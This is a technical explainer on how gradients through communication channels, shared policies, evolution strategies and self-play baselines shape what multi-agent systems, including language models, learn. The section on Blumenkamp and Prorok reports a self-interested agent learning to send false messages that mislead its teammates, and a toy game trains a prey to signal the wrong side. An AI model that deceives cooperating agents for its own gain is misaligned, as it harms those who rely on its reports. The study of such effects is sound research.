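A shared deterministic actor can accidentally learn to serve other agents, because a gradient passes through their actions. Some methods for communicating agents deliberately do something similar by training the sender of a message with a gradient that starts in the receiver's network. The sender then learns to help the receiver even if the program never adds their rewards together.

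### A message as an action or as part of the network

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways to train communication. In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is one more action. The sender picks a message from a fixed list, using its network's estimate of the expected return from each one. The program corrects these estimates with the sender's reward, and no gradient passes between agents. If each agent had its own reward, a RIAL sender would therefore learn the messages that raise its own return.

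In the second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender's network outputs a real number. During training, the program adds noise to this number, squashes it into the range from 0 to 1 and feeds it directly into the receiver's network. After training, the agents send only zeros and ones. Write m_i for the message from agent i, and Q_j for receiver j's prediction of its own return, given its observation o_j, the message and its action u_j. The receiver's error δ_j and its effect on the sender's weights θ_i are

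```
δ_j = y_j − Q_j(o_j, m_i, u_j)
y_j = r_j + γ max_u Q_j(next step)

∂(δ_j²)/∂θ_i = ∂(δ_j²)/∂m_i · ∂m_i/∂θ_i
             = −2 δ_j · ∂Q_j/∂m_i · ∂m_i/∂θ_i
```

The program treats the target y_j as a constant. The receiver's reward r_j enters through that target, but the sender's reward r_i does not appear in the formula. The full algorithm adds terms for later messages, because what j sends next may depend on what it received. The sender's reward can influence the message only through such a reply. The receiver's objective therefore trains the message even when agents do not share rewards. This follows from the formula, but the experiments could not show it because all the agents received one team reward.

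The gradient reduces the receiver's prediction error and does not directly raise its return. But the receiver chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so a message that improves its predictions usually increases its return.

DIAL also gives the sender more information to learn from. Suppose two agents each see a random bit, and only the second acts. Both earn +1 if the two bits and the action have an even sum, and −1 otherwise. Before the agents share a code, every message earns 0 on average, so a RIAL sender cannot learn which message is better. In DIAL, each update also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the updates from good and bad outcomes do not cancel. In a harder game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and exchanged one bit per step until each had to name the other's digit. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

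### A sender with something to hide

A small game shows how much depends on whose return trains the message. A prey hides on the left or the right with equal probability, and a predator searches one side. The predator gets 1 if it finds the prey; otherwise the prey gets 1. Before the search, the prey sends the predator a number m, equal to k if the prey is on the right and −k if it is on the left. The predator searches the right side with probability σ(bm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and b determines how the predator responds to m. It therefore finds the prey with probability σ(bk), whichever side the prey is on.

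Suppose b = 1 and k = 0, so the message contains no information yet. The program multiplies the gradient of the predator's log-probability by a return and follows it back through the message to k:

| Return used to train k | Average slope | What the prey learns to send |
|---|---|---|
| Predator's | +0.25 | Its true position |
| Prey's | −0.25 | The wrong side |
| Sum of both | 0 | Nothing in particular |
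| None (gradient stopped) | 0 | Nothing in particular |

The first row is the policy-gradient counterpart of DIAL. It trains the prey to give itself away.

### CommNet and IC3Net

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. Before each agent acts, it receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, the numbers inside the network. Sukhbaatar et al. assume that all agents receive the same reward, and treat them as parts of one large network. The update multiplies the log-probability gradients of all the agents' actions by the common return. In their traffic task, that return sums every car's delays and all the collisions, so CommNet acts there as a summed-return estimator.

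Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained a version in which messages were discrete symbols, treated as actions and credited with the same common return. With the simplest network, cars failed in 15.8 percent of episodes with discrete messages, 2.2 percent with CommNet, and 20.6 percent without communication. The discrete version and CommNet have the same objective, so the difference between them comes from how much the channel can carry and how well the sender can learn to use it.

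One large network needs one loss, as Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, point out, so CommNet can't train agents with different rewards. Their method, IC3Net, keeps the shared weights and the continuous channel but gives each agent its own reward. They describe it as several large networks with the same weights, each of which controls one agent. The network that controls agent i includes the parts that compute the other agents' messages to i. Agent i's score therefore has two parts:

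```
∇log π(a_i | o_i, m_j) = (part through i's own computation)
                       + (part through j's message)
```

Agent i's return multiplies both parts of the gradient. The second part changes how agent j writes its message, but agent j's return has no influence on that part. The update resembles own-return training because it uses only the diagonal of the table of terms, but it trains the content of messages to increase the receivers' returns.

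A gate controls whether an agent sends out its hidden state at each step. Opening or closing the gate is a sampled action, which REINFORCE trains on the sender's own return like any other action. Singh and colleagues tested the gate by using the same network to run the predators and a motionless prey. The prey earned 0.05 per step until a predator reached it, and nothing afterwards. It learned to keep its gate closed in every version of the task. When predators earned more for arriving together, they left their gates open almost all the time, and the prey took longer to learn to keep its gate closed. When predators had to split the reward, they rarely communicated, and mainly before they had found the prey.

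One network thus learned opposite habits for predators and prey from their separate rewards. But while the prey's gate is open, the predators' returns train its message to be useful to them, as in the first row of the table. The prey's own return can prevent this only by training the gate to close. Learning the gate can also be unstable. *When to Communicate* (2026) reports erratic communication during training when IC3Net's gate is trained with REINFORCE.

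In the traffic task, Singh and colleagues fixed the gates open, so IC3Net differed from CommNet mainly in its individual rewards. On the medium version, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3 percent of episodes and CommNet in 54.3 percent. Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to clearer credit for each car. The messages remained useful to other cars despite the individual rewards, as one would expect if the receivers' returns train the content.

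### Stopping the gradient at the channel

If a program stops the gradient at the channel, the receiver still learns to interpret messages, but the sender gets no gradient from the receiver's errors. The sender then learns only from whatever else trains the message. DIAL has no other training signal for the message, so the weights that produce it would stay at their random starting values. In CommNet and IC3Net, the message is a hidden state that the sender also uses to choose its own action, so it would still contain whatever helps the sender act. In RIAL, the gradient never crosses the channel, and the sender's return trains the message.

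Stopping the gradient between agents removes only the part of the update that accounts for a message's effect on the receiver. If the agents share a policy, the receiver's update still changes weights that the network uses to write messages.

Gradients passed through a channel don't account for all of a message's effects either. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues, 2021) used a version of DIAL to train two predators that shared weights and a team goal. Each predator knew only which prey its partner had to chase. The prey learned separately. The predators' average reward was −64.5 with private messages. It fell to −129.2 when the prey could overhear, slightly worse than the −119.8 of predators that couldn't communicate. However, the best results during training were better with public messages than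 with none.

The predators used a clear code in both cases. This may be because, in the formula for DIAL, the partner's prediction error trains the sender to be clear, and no term represents what an eavesdropper does with the information. If the message were an action, the sender's return would fall when the prey escaped, and the program could learn not to send revealing messages.

DIAL also cannot teach an agent to go to a place where it can send messages. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studied agents in a maze that could communicate only from working phone booths. Its method passed gradients between agents only at steps where a message got through, and added a separate reward for finding the booths.

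### Training one agent to use messages selfishly

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team to communicate and then replaced one member with a self-interested agent. Each agent encodes what it sees, sends the encoding to neighbors within range and combines what it receives before acting. Agent j's policy π^j(a^j | z) therefore depends on z, the observations of all the agents.

The team learns from the cooperative gradient, which applies each agent's advantage A^i to the log-probability of every agent's action:

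```
cooperative:      Σ_i Σ_j E[ A^i ∇_θ log π^j(a^j | z) ]
self-interested:      Σ_j E[ A^n ∇_θn log π^j(a^j | z) ]
```

Their first lemma states that the cooperative gradient converges with probability one to a local maximum of the agents' total expected return. It is a summed-return estimator, so it follows the gradient of that total, and a standard convergence theorem applies if the policy is differentiable, the updates are slow enough and the critic has a suitable form.

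The self-interested gradient uses only the advantage of the selfish agent, n, and changes only that agent's weights, θn. It still includes the log-probabilities of the other agents' actions, because agent n can influence those actions through its messages. Without messages, these terms would contribute nothing to the gradient. By a second lemma, this gradient converges to a local maximum of agent n's own expected return while the team's weights θc stay fixed. In the prey game, it corresponds to the row with slope −0.25.

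The experiments used three tasks on grids. In the first, six agents explored a map of 24 by 24 cells with random obstacles, and each earned 1 for entering a cell that nobody had visited. In the second, six agents started in the left half of a map and had to pass through a single opening to earn rewards for new cells in the right half. In the third, sixteen agents in a small warehouse each earned 1 for every step spent at their own goal. No two could occupy the same cell. The table gives average returns per agent:

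| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Fully cooperative team, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Selfish agent, without messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, with messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Its teammates, when it sends no messages | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Its teammates, when it sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
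| Selfish agent, after the team re-adapts | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Its teammates, after they re-adapt | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

While the team's policy was frozen, communication raised the selfish agent's return by 128, 229 and 112 percent in the three tasks. In the two coverage tasks, it gained about as much as its teammates lost in total. In path planning, it gained about 20 while its fifteen teammates lost about 287 in total. The agent's update gave no weight to its teammates' returns, so it could favor a small gain for the agent however much the team lost.

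To see what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second network to reconstruct an agent's map or goal from its message. The reconstructions were accurate for cooperative agents and false for the selfish one. The second network had trained only on cooperative agents' messages, so a new but honest code might also have produced false reconstructions. But the frozen teammates had learned to read the same cooperative code, and their estimates of which cells the team had covered became wrong too. The selfish agent had no reason to mislead when resources were not shared, and when it had half of a map to itself, its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

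Once the team resumed training, its returns recovered, and the selfish agent ended up worse off than it had been without messages. The same happens in the prey game. Against a predator with b fixed at 1, the prey learns a negative k and points to the wrong side. If the predator then trains while k stays fixed, b becomes negative too, so the predator takes each message to mean the opposite side and finds the prey more than half the time. If both learned at once, each from its own return, small steps would move b and k in a circle around zero, where messages mean nothing. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work.

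These results depend on the separate weights. On a fully shared policy, θn would equal θ, and the self-interested gradient would become a one-return joint estimator that trains every copy to increase agent n's return. If every copy applied that formula to its own advantage, the updates would sum to the cooperative gradient. To train copies on one network to use messages selfishly, a program would have to let copy i's advantage change the weights only through copy i's own computation, including its messages, and block the paths through the other copies' computation.

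When agents share a policy, an update that changes how they write messages also changes how they read them, so the policy has no teammates whose behavior stays fixed for it to exploit. An agent can deceive the others only if its input distinguishes it from them.

### Whose loss trains a language model that sends messages?

Language-model agents usually communicate in text. Gradients do not pass through the choice of a word, so a sender that writes text has to learn from rewards, as in RIAL, or from examples. Recent methods instead pass internal numbers from one model to another, which makes training like DIAL's possible.

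Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to this setup in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. A reasoning model sends hidden states to an actor model, which carries out the task. They first train the actor to use these messages, then freeze it and train a separate reasoning model to write shorter messages, as short as eight vectors. The main loss is the actor's error in predicting the correct response. Two further terms keep the actor's behavior and internal features close to those produced by the full-length message. All three terms depend on how the message affects the actor, but this stage updates only the reasoning model's weights.

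*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of agents that run on one model with different prompts. Each agent adds to a key-value cache, the stored internal results that a language model uses to access earlier text, and the last agent gives the answer. According to the method section, the gradient of the last agent's error passes through every stage, which would train all the senders on the final receiver's loss. But according to a figure caption, the earlier agents run without gradient updates, and training changes only the last agent's added weights. In that case the gradient stops at the cache, and only the last agent learns, by getting better at using what the others send. The method raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 50.0 to 76.7 percent, but either version could have produced that gain.

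In many other systems, no loss trains the sender:

- *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) trains a translator between the caches of two frozen models.
- *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (2026) keeps all the language models frozen and trains a generator that turns the sender's hidden states into temporary changes to the receiver's weights.
- Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, train nothing, and let the receiver's query determine which parts of the sender's cache to transfer.

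Copies of one model often need no training to share information because they already store it in the same form. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that they can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned conversion. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) makes the same distinction.

A sender can also learn to serve the group when no gradient passes through the channel. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) gives the same advantage to every agent that took part in an attempt, so the team's result trains each sender. It also rewards each agent separately for its own answer, to discourage agents from passing on noisy messages and leaving the rest of the system to compensate.

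The agents in these systems all work toward one correct answer, so training a sender on the receiver's loss creates no conflict. If two copies of a model negotiated over a channel that passes gradients, each copy's loss would train the other to reveal whatever helped its opponent get a better deal.

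## What do evolution strategies show about effects through copies?

Evolution strategies train a network without backpropagation. The program adds random noise to the weights, runs episodes with the changed network, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Salimans, Ho and colleagues scaled it up to deep networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). With 1,440 processes running episodes in parallel, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. The processes shared their random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' noise and needed to send only its return.

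Let F(θ) be the score of the weights θ. Let ε contain one random number per weight, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ set the size of the noise. Then

```
∇ E[ F(θ + σε) ] = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]
```

The left side is the gradient of a blurred F, averaged over nearby weights. The formula is the score-function estimator again, with a random choice of weights in place of a random choice of actions. To reduce noise, Salimans and colleagues tried every ε with both signs, which gives the estimate

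```
[ F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε) ] / (2σ) · ε
```

The evolution strategies formula does not assign credit to individual actions. With a policy gradient, the programmer of a shared policy has to choose which return multiplies each action's term in the gradient. With evolution strategies, the programmer chooses which copies run on the changed weights and whose return counts as F.

### Changing one copy or both

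In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared policy has one weight, p. Start at p = 0.5 and try steps of 0.1 in both directions, always recording copy 1's expected return:

| Who changes | Return at 0.6 | Return at 0.4 | Difference ÷ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 2.44 | 2.04 | +2 |
| Copy 1 only | 2.10 | 2.40 | −1.5 |
| Copy 2 only | 2.60 | 1.90 | +3.5 |

These slopes match the earlier derivatives, and the first is the sum of the other two. Someone who can run the policy but has never seen the training code can therefore measure the cross effect, either directly or by subtracting the second slope from the first.

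The simplest evolution-strategies program perturbs the one set of weights that every copy shares, so all the copies change at once and the first row applies. It trains the copies to cooperate even if F is just one copy's return. By default, a policy-gradient program that pools each copy's own experience trains each copy to pursue its own return instead. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the simplest evolution-strategies program learns nothing, like the one-return joint estimator. To learn such a game, it has to keep the opponent on the old weights.

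### Separate noise for each copy

Changing one player at a time is slow when there are many players, because each needs its own set of games. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, change all the players at once but give each one independent noise. If x holds all the players' weights, z the noise, and u_i player i's return, then player i's update is

```
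g_i = (1/σ) u_i(x + σz) z_i
```

On average, this equals the effect of player i's own weights on its own return. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose each copy's p moves to 0.6 or 0.4 independently:

| Copy 1's p | Copy 2's p | Copy 1's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.04 |

Copy 1's return averages 2.10 when its own p is 0.6 and 2.40 when it is 0.4, which again gives a slope of −1.5. When the same games are grouped by copy 2's p, copy 1's return averages 2.60 at 0.6 and 1.90 at 0.4, a slope of +3.5. Multiplying every player's return by every player's noise would therefore estimate all the terms in the table from one set of games. Martin and Sandholm keep only the diagonal terms, which multiply each player's return by its own noise.

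The main tests of the method were auctions with 10 or 20 bidders. For a given number of updates, it came about as close to equilibrium as changing one player at a time, and it took much less computing time. Each player in these tests has its own weights, so the players aren't copies of one network. A program could still use the formula on a shared network by giving each copy its own noise and adding up the updates, which would be own-return training. Giving all the copies the same noise produces the case in the first row of the earlier table.

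#### Selection among individuals

The same reasoning applies to a population of slightly different policies that meet one another at random. An individual that cooperates more lowers its own score and raises its partners' scores. Because the partners' weights are unrelated to its own, the benefit to them does not favor any particular change of weights. Selection on individual scores therefore follows the second row, −1.5, even if every individual descends from one network.

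If each individual instead plays only against exact copies of itself, selection follows the first row. In the intermediate case, an individual meets its own copy with probability r and a random partner otherwise. The slope at p = 0.5 is −1.5 + 3.5r, so r has the same role as the effective weight w. Selection therefore leads to full defection when r is below 1/4 and to full cooperation when r is above 2/3, the same thresholds found earlier for w.

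Subtracting the population's average score can change the objective when individuals play each other. The average is a valid baseline when they play alone, because one individual's noise cannot then affect another's score. Suppose instead that N individuals play in pairs and the program subtracts the average score of the other N − 1 from each individual's score. That average includes the partner's score, which the individual's noise can affect, so the update gives the partner's return a weight of −1/(N − 1). With 30 individuals the weight is only about −0.03, but with two it is −1, and each individual learns to beat its partner rather than to earn more.

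### Changing every copy but scoring regret

A program can also change every copy and still lead to defection. In *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, Li and Wellman (2021) search for shared equilibria in symmetric games with a program that has two loops. The inner loop keeps everyone else on the current strategy and uses evolution strategies to find one player's best reply. The strategy's regret is the amount that player gains by switching to that reply. The outer loop changes everyone's strategy to lower this regret.

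In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is always to defect, and a policy that cooperates with probability p has a regret of p + p². Regret is 0.96 at p = 0.6 and 0.56 at p = 0.4, so minimizing it pushes p down with a slope of −2. The outer loop changes both copies, as in the first row of the earlier table, but it moves p the other way because it minimizes regret. Since regret is a single function, following its exact gradient downhill cannot cycle the way own-return training does in rock-paper-scissors. It could still get stuck at a local minimum, and the inner loop finds only an approximate best reply.

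Li and Wellman's method trains a strategy that interacts with copies of itself. They tested it on auctions with known solutions. When there are two bidders, their values for the item are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and the winner pays its own bid, the equilibrium is for each to bid half its value. The method learned this strategy, along with the known solutions for auctions in which the winner pays the second- or third-highest bid. It did not reproduce the known solutions for auctions in which every bidder pays.

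Scoring plain returns would have given a different result in the first auction. Suppose the maximum value is 1 and both bidders bid a fraction k of their value. Each bidder's expected return is then (1 − k)/3. If the program changes both bidders together, the slope of this return is −1/3 at every k, and the policy learns to bid almost nothing, because lowering both bids in proportion reduces what the winner pays without changing who wins. If one bidder changes alone, the slope of its expected return is (1 − 2k)/(3k), which is zero at the equilibrium, k = 1/2.

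### Measuring the cross effect in a trained network

The comparison of the three rows also works for a network with many weights. It requires a way to load different weights for different copies, but no gradients:

1. Choose a direction d, which is a list of changes to the weights, and a step size c.
2. Run episodes with θ + cd and with θ − cd in three arrangements: change every copy, change only copy i, and change every copy except i.
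3. Use the same random seeds for both signs.
4. Record copy i's average return each time, subtract the result for θ − cd from the result for θ + cd, and divide by 2c.
5. Check that the first slope equals the sum of the other two, within the measurement error.

The third arrangement changes all the other copies together because changing just one may have only a tiny effect, as in the public-goods game with 100 copies. If the copies occupy seats with different interests, the test has to score each seat separately.

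Step 4 requires the raw returns. Salimans and colleagues replace returns with their ranks during training, and other programs rescale them. Either change can make training more stable, but the slopes from the three arrangements would then no longer add up.

Trying only one sign can introduce an error. For example, comparing p = 0.6 with p = 0.5 gives slopes of 1.9, −1.5 and 3.5, so the sum is off by 0.1. Trying both signs cancels this error, and the result is exact whenever the return is quadratic in the weights.

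#### How many episodes it takes

In a single game of the prisoner's dilemma, a copy can earn anything from 0 to 5, so measuring a difference of a few tenths takes many games. Pairing the seeds helps. Give each copy a random number between 0 and 1, use the same number in both runs, and let the copy cooperate if the number is below its p. A changed copy then acts differently in the two runs only when its number falls between 0.4 and 0.6. To measure a slope with a standard error of 0.5, each run needs about this many games:

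| Who changes | Unrelated seeds | Paired seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 710 | 240 |
| Copy 1 only | 730 | 40 |
| Copy 2 only | 710 | 200 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many games. The advantage of pairing is smaller in long episodes, because one different action can change everything that follows.

For language models, pairing means scoring both signs on the same batch of prompts. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) note in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this cancels whatever the two scores have in common, such as the prompts' difficulty. Making the model always choose its most probable output would remove the sampling noise, but it could change the result. A policy that cooperates with probability 0.6 would then always cooperate, and one that cooperates with probability 0.4 would always defect.

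#### How the number of weights matters

A random direction is a poor choice for this test when the network has millions of weights. For a step of fixed length, the typical change in return shrinks with the square root of the number of weights, while the noise from playing episodes stays the same. So the number of episodes needed to detect the change grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

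Recovering the whole gradient is just as demanding. Kaya and Hashemi calculate the error for a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, assuming the score changes linearly with the weights and each evaluation is exact. With N random directions, the expected squared error is (mn + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need about 17 million directions to bring the error down to the size of the gradient itself.

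Training can succeed with far fewer samples, because the updates need only be right on average, and much of the error may lie in directions that barely affect the score. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. For instance, feeding in every feature twice doubles a model's weights without making the task harder.

The test avoids the problem if d is a direction that someone has a reason to examine. A natural choice is the change in weights between two versions of the network saved a short stretch of training apart. The slopes along d then indicate which effects the training took into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, own-return training lowers p, so along its direction a copy's own effect is +1.5 and the total is −2. Summed-return training raises p, which reverses both signs. If the own effect and the total have the same sign,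 the test can't tell the two kinds of training apart. One noisy update can also point in a misleading direction, so the comparison should cover several stretches of training. The test measures only the effect of a change in the weights, so measuring a finished policy's preferences takes other methods.

### Language models trained by evolution strategies

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, although researchers had long thought that language models had too many weights for it. Each update used only 30 noisy versions of the model, and each version solved the problems alone. In one task, the model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a target value. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5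 percent for the best reinforcement learning run.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, greatly reduced the computing resources needed for large populations by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. Their method, EGGROLL, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 percent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, it performed as well as ordinary evolution strategies and ran faster. But Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, too, had their language models work alone on reasoning tasks, and left interaction with other agents to future work.

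Kaya and Hashemi prove that, with the noise EGGROLL uses to save compute, its average update need not be the gradient of any function, and they construct an example in which it moves away from a maximum. Circling in such work would therefore not prove that the copies' interests conflict, because the estimator can cause it even with a single objective. The update is exact for quadratic functions, and for other functions the discrepancy shrinks as the noise gets smaller.

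Other recent work improves evolution strategies without adding interaction. *ESSAM* (2026) combines them with a search for weights whose neighbors also score well, and applies the combination to mathematical reasoning. In *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026), the cooperation is between searches over different parts of one model's weights, not between agents as the title suggests.

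*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) comes closest to training through copies. The model gives a direct answer and a second answer about its own knowledge, and the reward depends on the combination of the two. Changing the weights changes both answers, and the reward reflects both changes. The paper argues that ordinary gradient training cannot optimize this reward directly because it updates the model on the error of one output at a time. This is true of training on separate examples, but a one-return joint estimator could optimize the reward by multiplying it by the log-probability gradients of both answers. Both answers share one reward, so one answer's reward could not rise while the other's fell.

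None of these language-model experiments trains interacting copies with separate rewards. Sarkar and colleagues suggest optimizing whole systems of language models end to end. If those models shared weights and the program added the same noise to all of them, each model's update would include its effects on the others, whether or not the designer intended it.

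## What changes when one policy plays several seats?

When one language model plays every seat of a game, it trains against copies of itself, and each seat has its own reward. Some seats may have a better chance of winning than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good moves than a win from the second. Training programs correct for this by subtracting an average return before they update the weights. Some ways of computing that average only reduce noise, while others change whose reward the model learns to pursue.

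A pooled advantage subtracts one average for all seats, while a role-conditioned advantage subtracts each seat's own average, so a move gets credit only when its seat does better than usual.

### One running average per game and seat

*SPIRAL* trains a language model on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a negotiation over wood and gold. The system prompt specifies which player the model is. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

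For each game G and seat p, the program keeps a running average b of past returns, starting at zero. After each game it computes

```
b_G,p  ←  0.95 b_G,p + 0.05 R_p
A_G,p  =  R_p − b_G,p
```

It then multiplies the log-probability gradients of everything the model wrote in seat p by A_G,p. This is an own-return estimator because it weights each seat's text only by that seat's result.

The average in the second line already includes the return of the game being scored, which the model's moves affected. This is harmless here because substituting the first line into the second gives 0.95 times the difference between R_p and the old average, so every advantage is 5 percent smaller.

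After training on all three games, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5 percent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0 percent. When trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, the same model averaged 39.7 percent. In a run on Kuhn poker, the model's win rate against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50 and 53 percent, because its opponent improved along with it.

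The ablation removed the baselines and used the raw returns. After about 200 steps, the model's reasoning had shrunk from thousands of characters to almost nothing. A typical response was an empty reasoning block followed by the move "bet". Accuracy fell from 35 to 12 percent in mathematics and from 44 to 40 percent in general reasoning. The size of the gradient spiked and then dropped almost to zero, whereas with the baselines it stayed near 0.1. The model still learned to play the game, though more slowly at first.

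*SPIRAL* attributes the collapse to noisy gradients, which made the model swing between extreme strategies until it settled on very short responses. The reward depends only on who wins, so a model that can pick a good move without writing down its reasoning loses no reward by leaving it out.

### A poor baseline adds noise, not bias

Because scores average to zero, subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the seat's actions in that game cannot affect the baseline. The baseline does not have to be accurate or specific to a seat.

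*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for self-play with language models. It defines the objective for each seat separately, with the opponent held fixed, because the average return over both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero. For the same reason, the self-play update in *Best Response Shaping* has no effect in zero-sum games.

A pooled baseline in a zero-sum game is no better than none, because every game adds one return and its negative to the pool, which keeps the average at or near zero. The *SPIRAL* ablation had no baseline, but a pooled one would have given it almost the same advantages.

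Suppose the first seat wins 70 percent of games and there are no draws. Its average return is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second seat's is −0.4:

| Result | Share of games | Pooled advantage | Role-conditioned advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seat wins | 70% | +1 | +0.6 |
| First seat loses | 30% | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second seat wins | 30% | +1 | +1.4 |
| Second seat loses | 70% | −1 | −0.6 |
| Mean squared advantage | | 1 | 0.84 |

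The noise in the gradient grows with the mean squared advantage, so separate baselines remove about 16 percent of the variance here. They would remove about half if the first seat won 85 percent of games, and none if the seats were evenly matched.

*Breaking the Impasse* is right that a global baseline estimates both roles' expected returns poorly, but wrong that this leads to "biased gradients". In the example, the pooled baseline leaves an average advantage of +0.4 on everything the model does in the first seat, good or bad, and −0.4 on everything it does in the second. The effect on the gradient averages out over many games but not within a single batch, and because the seats share weights, noise from one seat also disturbs the model's play in the other.

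The collapse in *SPIRAL* is therefore not evidence that the model without baselines was pursuing a different objective, because both versions trained each seat to win. If the seats had been evenly matched throughout training, the two versions would have been almost identical. So noise can explain the difference only if the seats were quite uneven for part of the training or if a small amount of extra noise was enough to cause the collapse.

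Separate baselines don't guarantee stability either. Li and colleagues trained on hundreds of game variants, most of which came up only a few times. With *SPIRAL*'s decay rate, an average that starts at zero reaches only 40 percent of the true value after ten games, so rare variants have almost no baseline. In their runs, the method peaked early, usually within 40 steps, then scored well below its starting point for most of training.

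CRAB, an alternative to *SPIRAL*'s baselines, combines two estimates of a seat's expected return. One is the average return from the other episodes of the same game and seat in the current batch. The other is a prediction from the game's rules and size, fitted on earlier batches. CRAB also subtracts a value for the current position, computed before the model moves. None of these quantities depends on the action being scored, so the objective stays the same. One 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.5 percent on 13 reasoning tests before this training. Its best result after training was 62.7 percent with *SPIRAL*'s baselines and 64.9 percent with CRAB. CRAB also did better on the other three models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

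#### A baseline that depends on the result

*Breaking the Impasse* uses a baseline that changes the objective, to address a problem that arises when one outcome becomes nearly certain. An ordinary baseline then matches the usual return, so the advantages shrink to zero and learning stops, even if both seats are playing badly.

To restart learning, the method changes the baseline it subtracts from the return. It uses the highest value the seat's running average has reached so far when a game ends in the usual way, and the lowest when it ends in a rare way. A coefficient between 0 and 1 controls how much this value replaces the ordinary baseline, and it rises as outcomes become more uniform.

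Suppose the first seat nearly always wins, and its running average has ranged from 0 to 0.8 while the second seat's has ranged from −0.8 to 0. At full strength, the first seat's advantage is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a win and −1 − 0 = −1 for a loss. The gap between winning and losing is therefore 1.2 for that seat, compared with 2 under the raw rewards. For the second seat, the gap grows to 2.8. The baseline depends on the result, which depends partly on the moves, so the average gradient changes. The method is designed to give the seat that usually loses a stronger incentive than the one that usually wins. In a negotiation game, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate against three outside opponents to 32.4 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for *SPIRAL*.

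### Subtracting the average of the same episode

A baseline can also change the objective by accident. Suppose n copies play in one episode, and the program subtracts their average return from each copy's return to correct for easy and hard episodes. A copy's actions can affect the other copies' returns, which are part of that average. The following result is derived from the formulas, not from an experiment.

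With two copies, the advantage is

```
A_1 = R_1 − ½(R_1 + R_2) = ½(R_1 − R_2)
```

Each copy is trained to raise its own return and, with equal weight, to lower the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.5, the four outcomes give copy 1 these terms:

| Actions | R₁, R₂ | Advantage | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | −2.5 | 2 | −5 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 2.5 | −2 | −5 |
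| D, D | 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | | | | −2.5 |

The own-return estimator gives −1.5. The new figure is −2.5, half the difference between the own effect (−1.5) and the cross effect (3.5). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection now both have an advantage of zero, because neither copy did better than the other.

In this game the copies learn to defect either way. In others the baseline reverses the outcome:

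| Game | Own-return update | With the same-episode baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, p = 0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Stag Hunt, hunting stag with p = 0.9 | +0.35 | −0.5 |
| Public-goods game, two copies | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two taxis with one team reward, p = 0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Zero-sum game of picking 0 or 1 | +1 | +1 |

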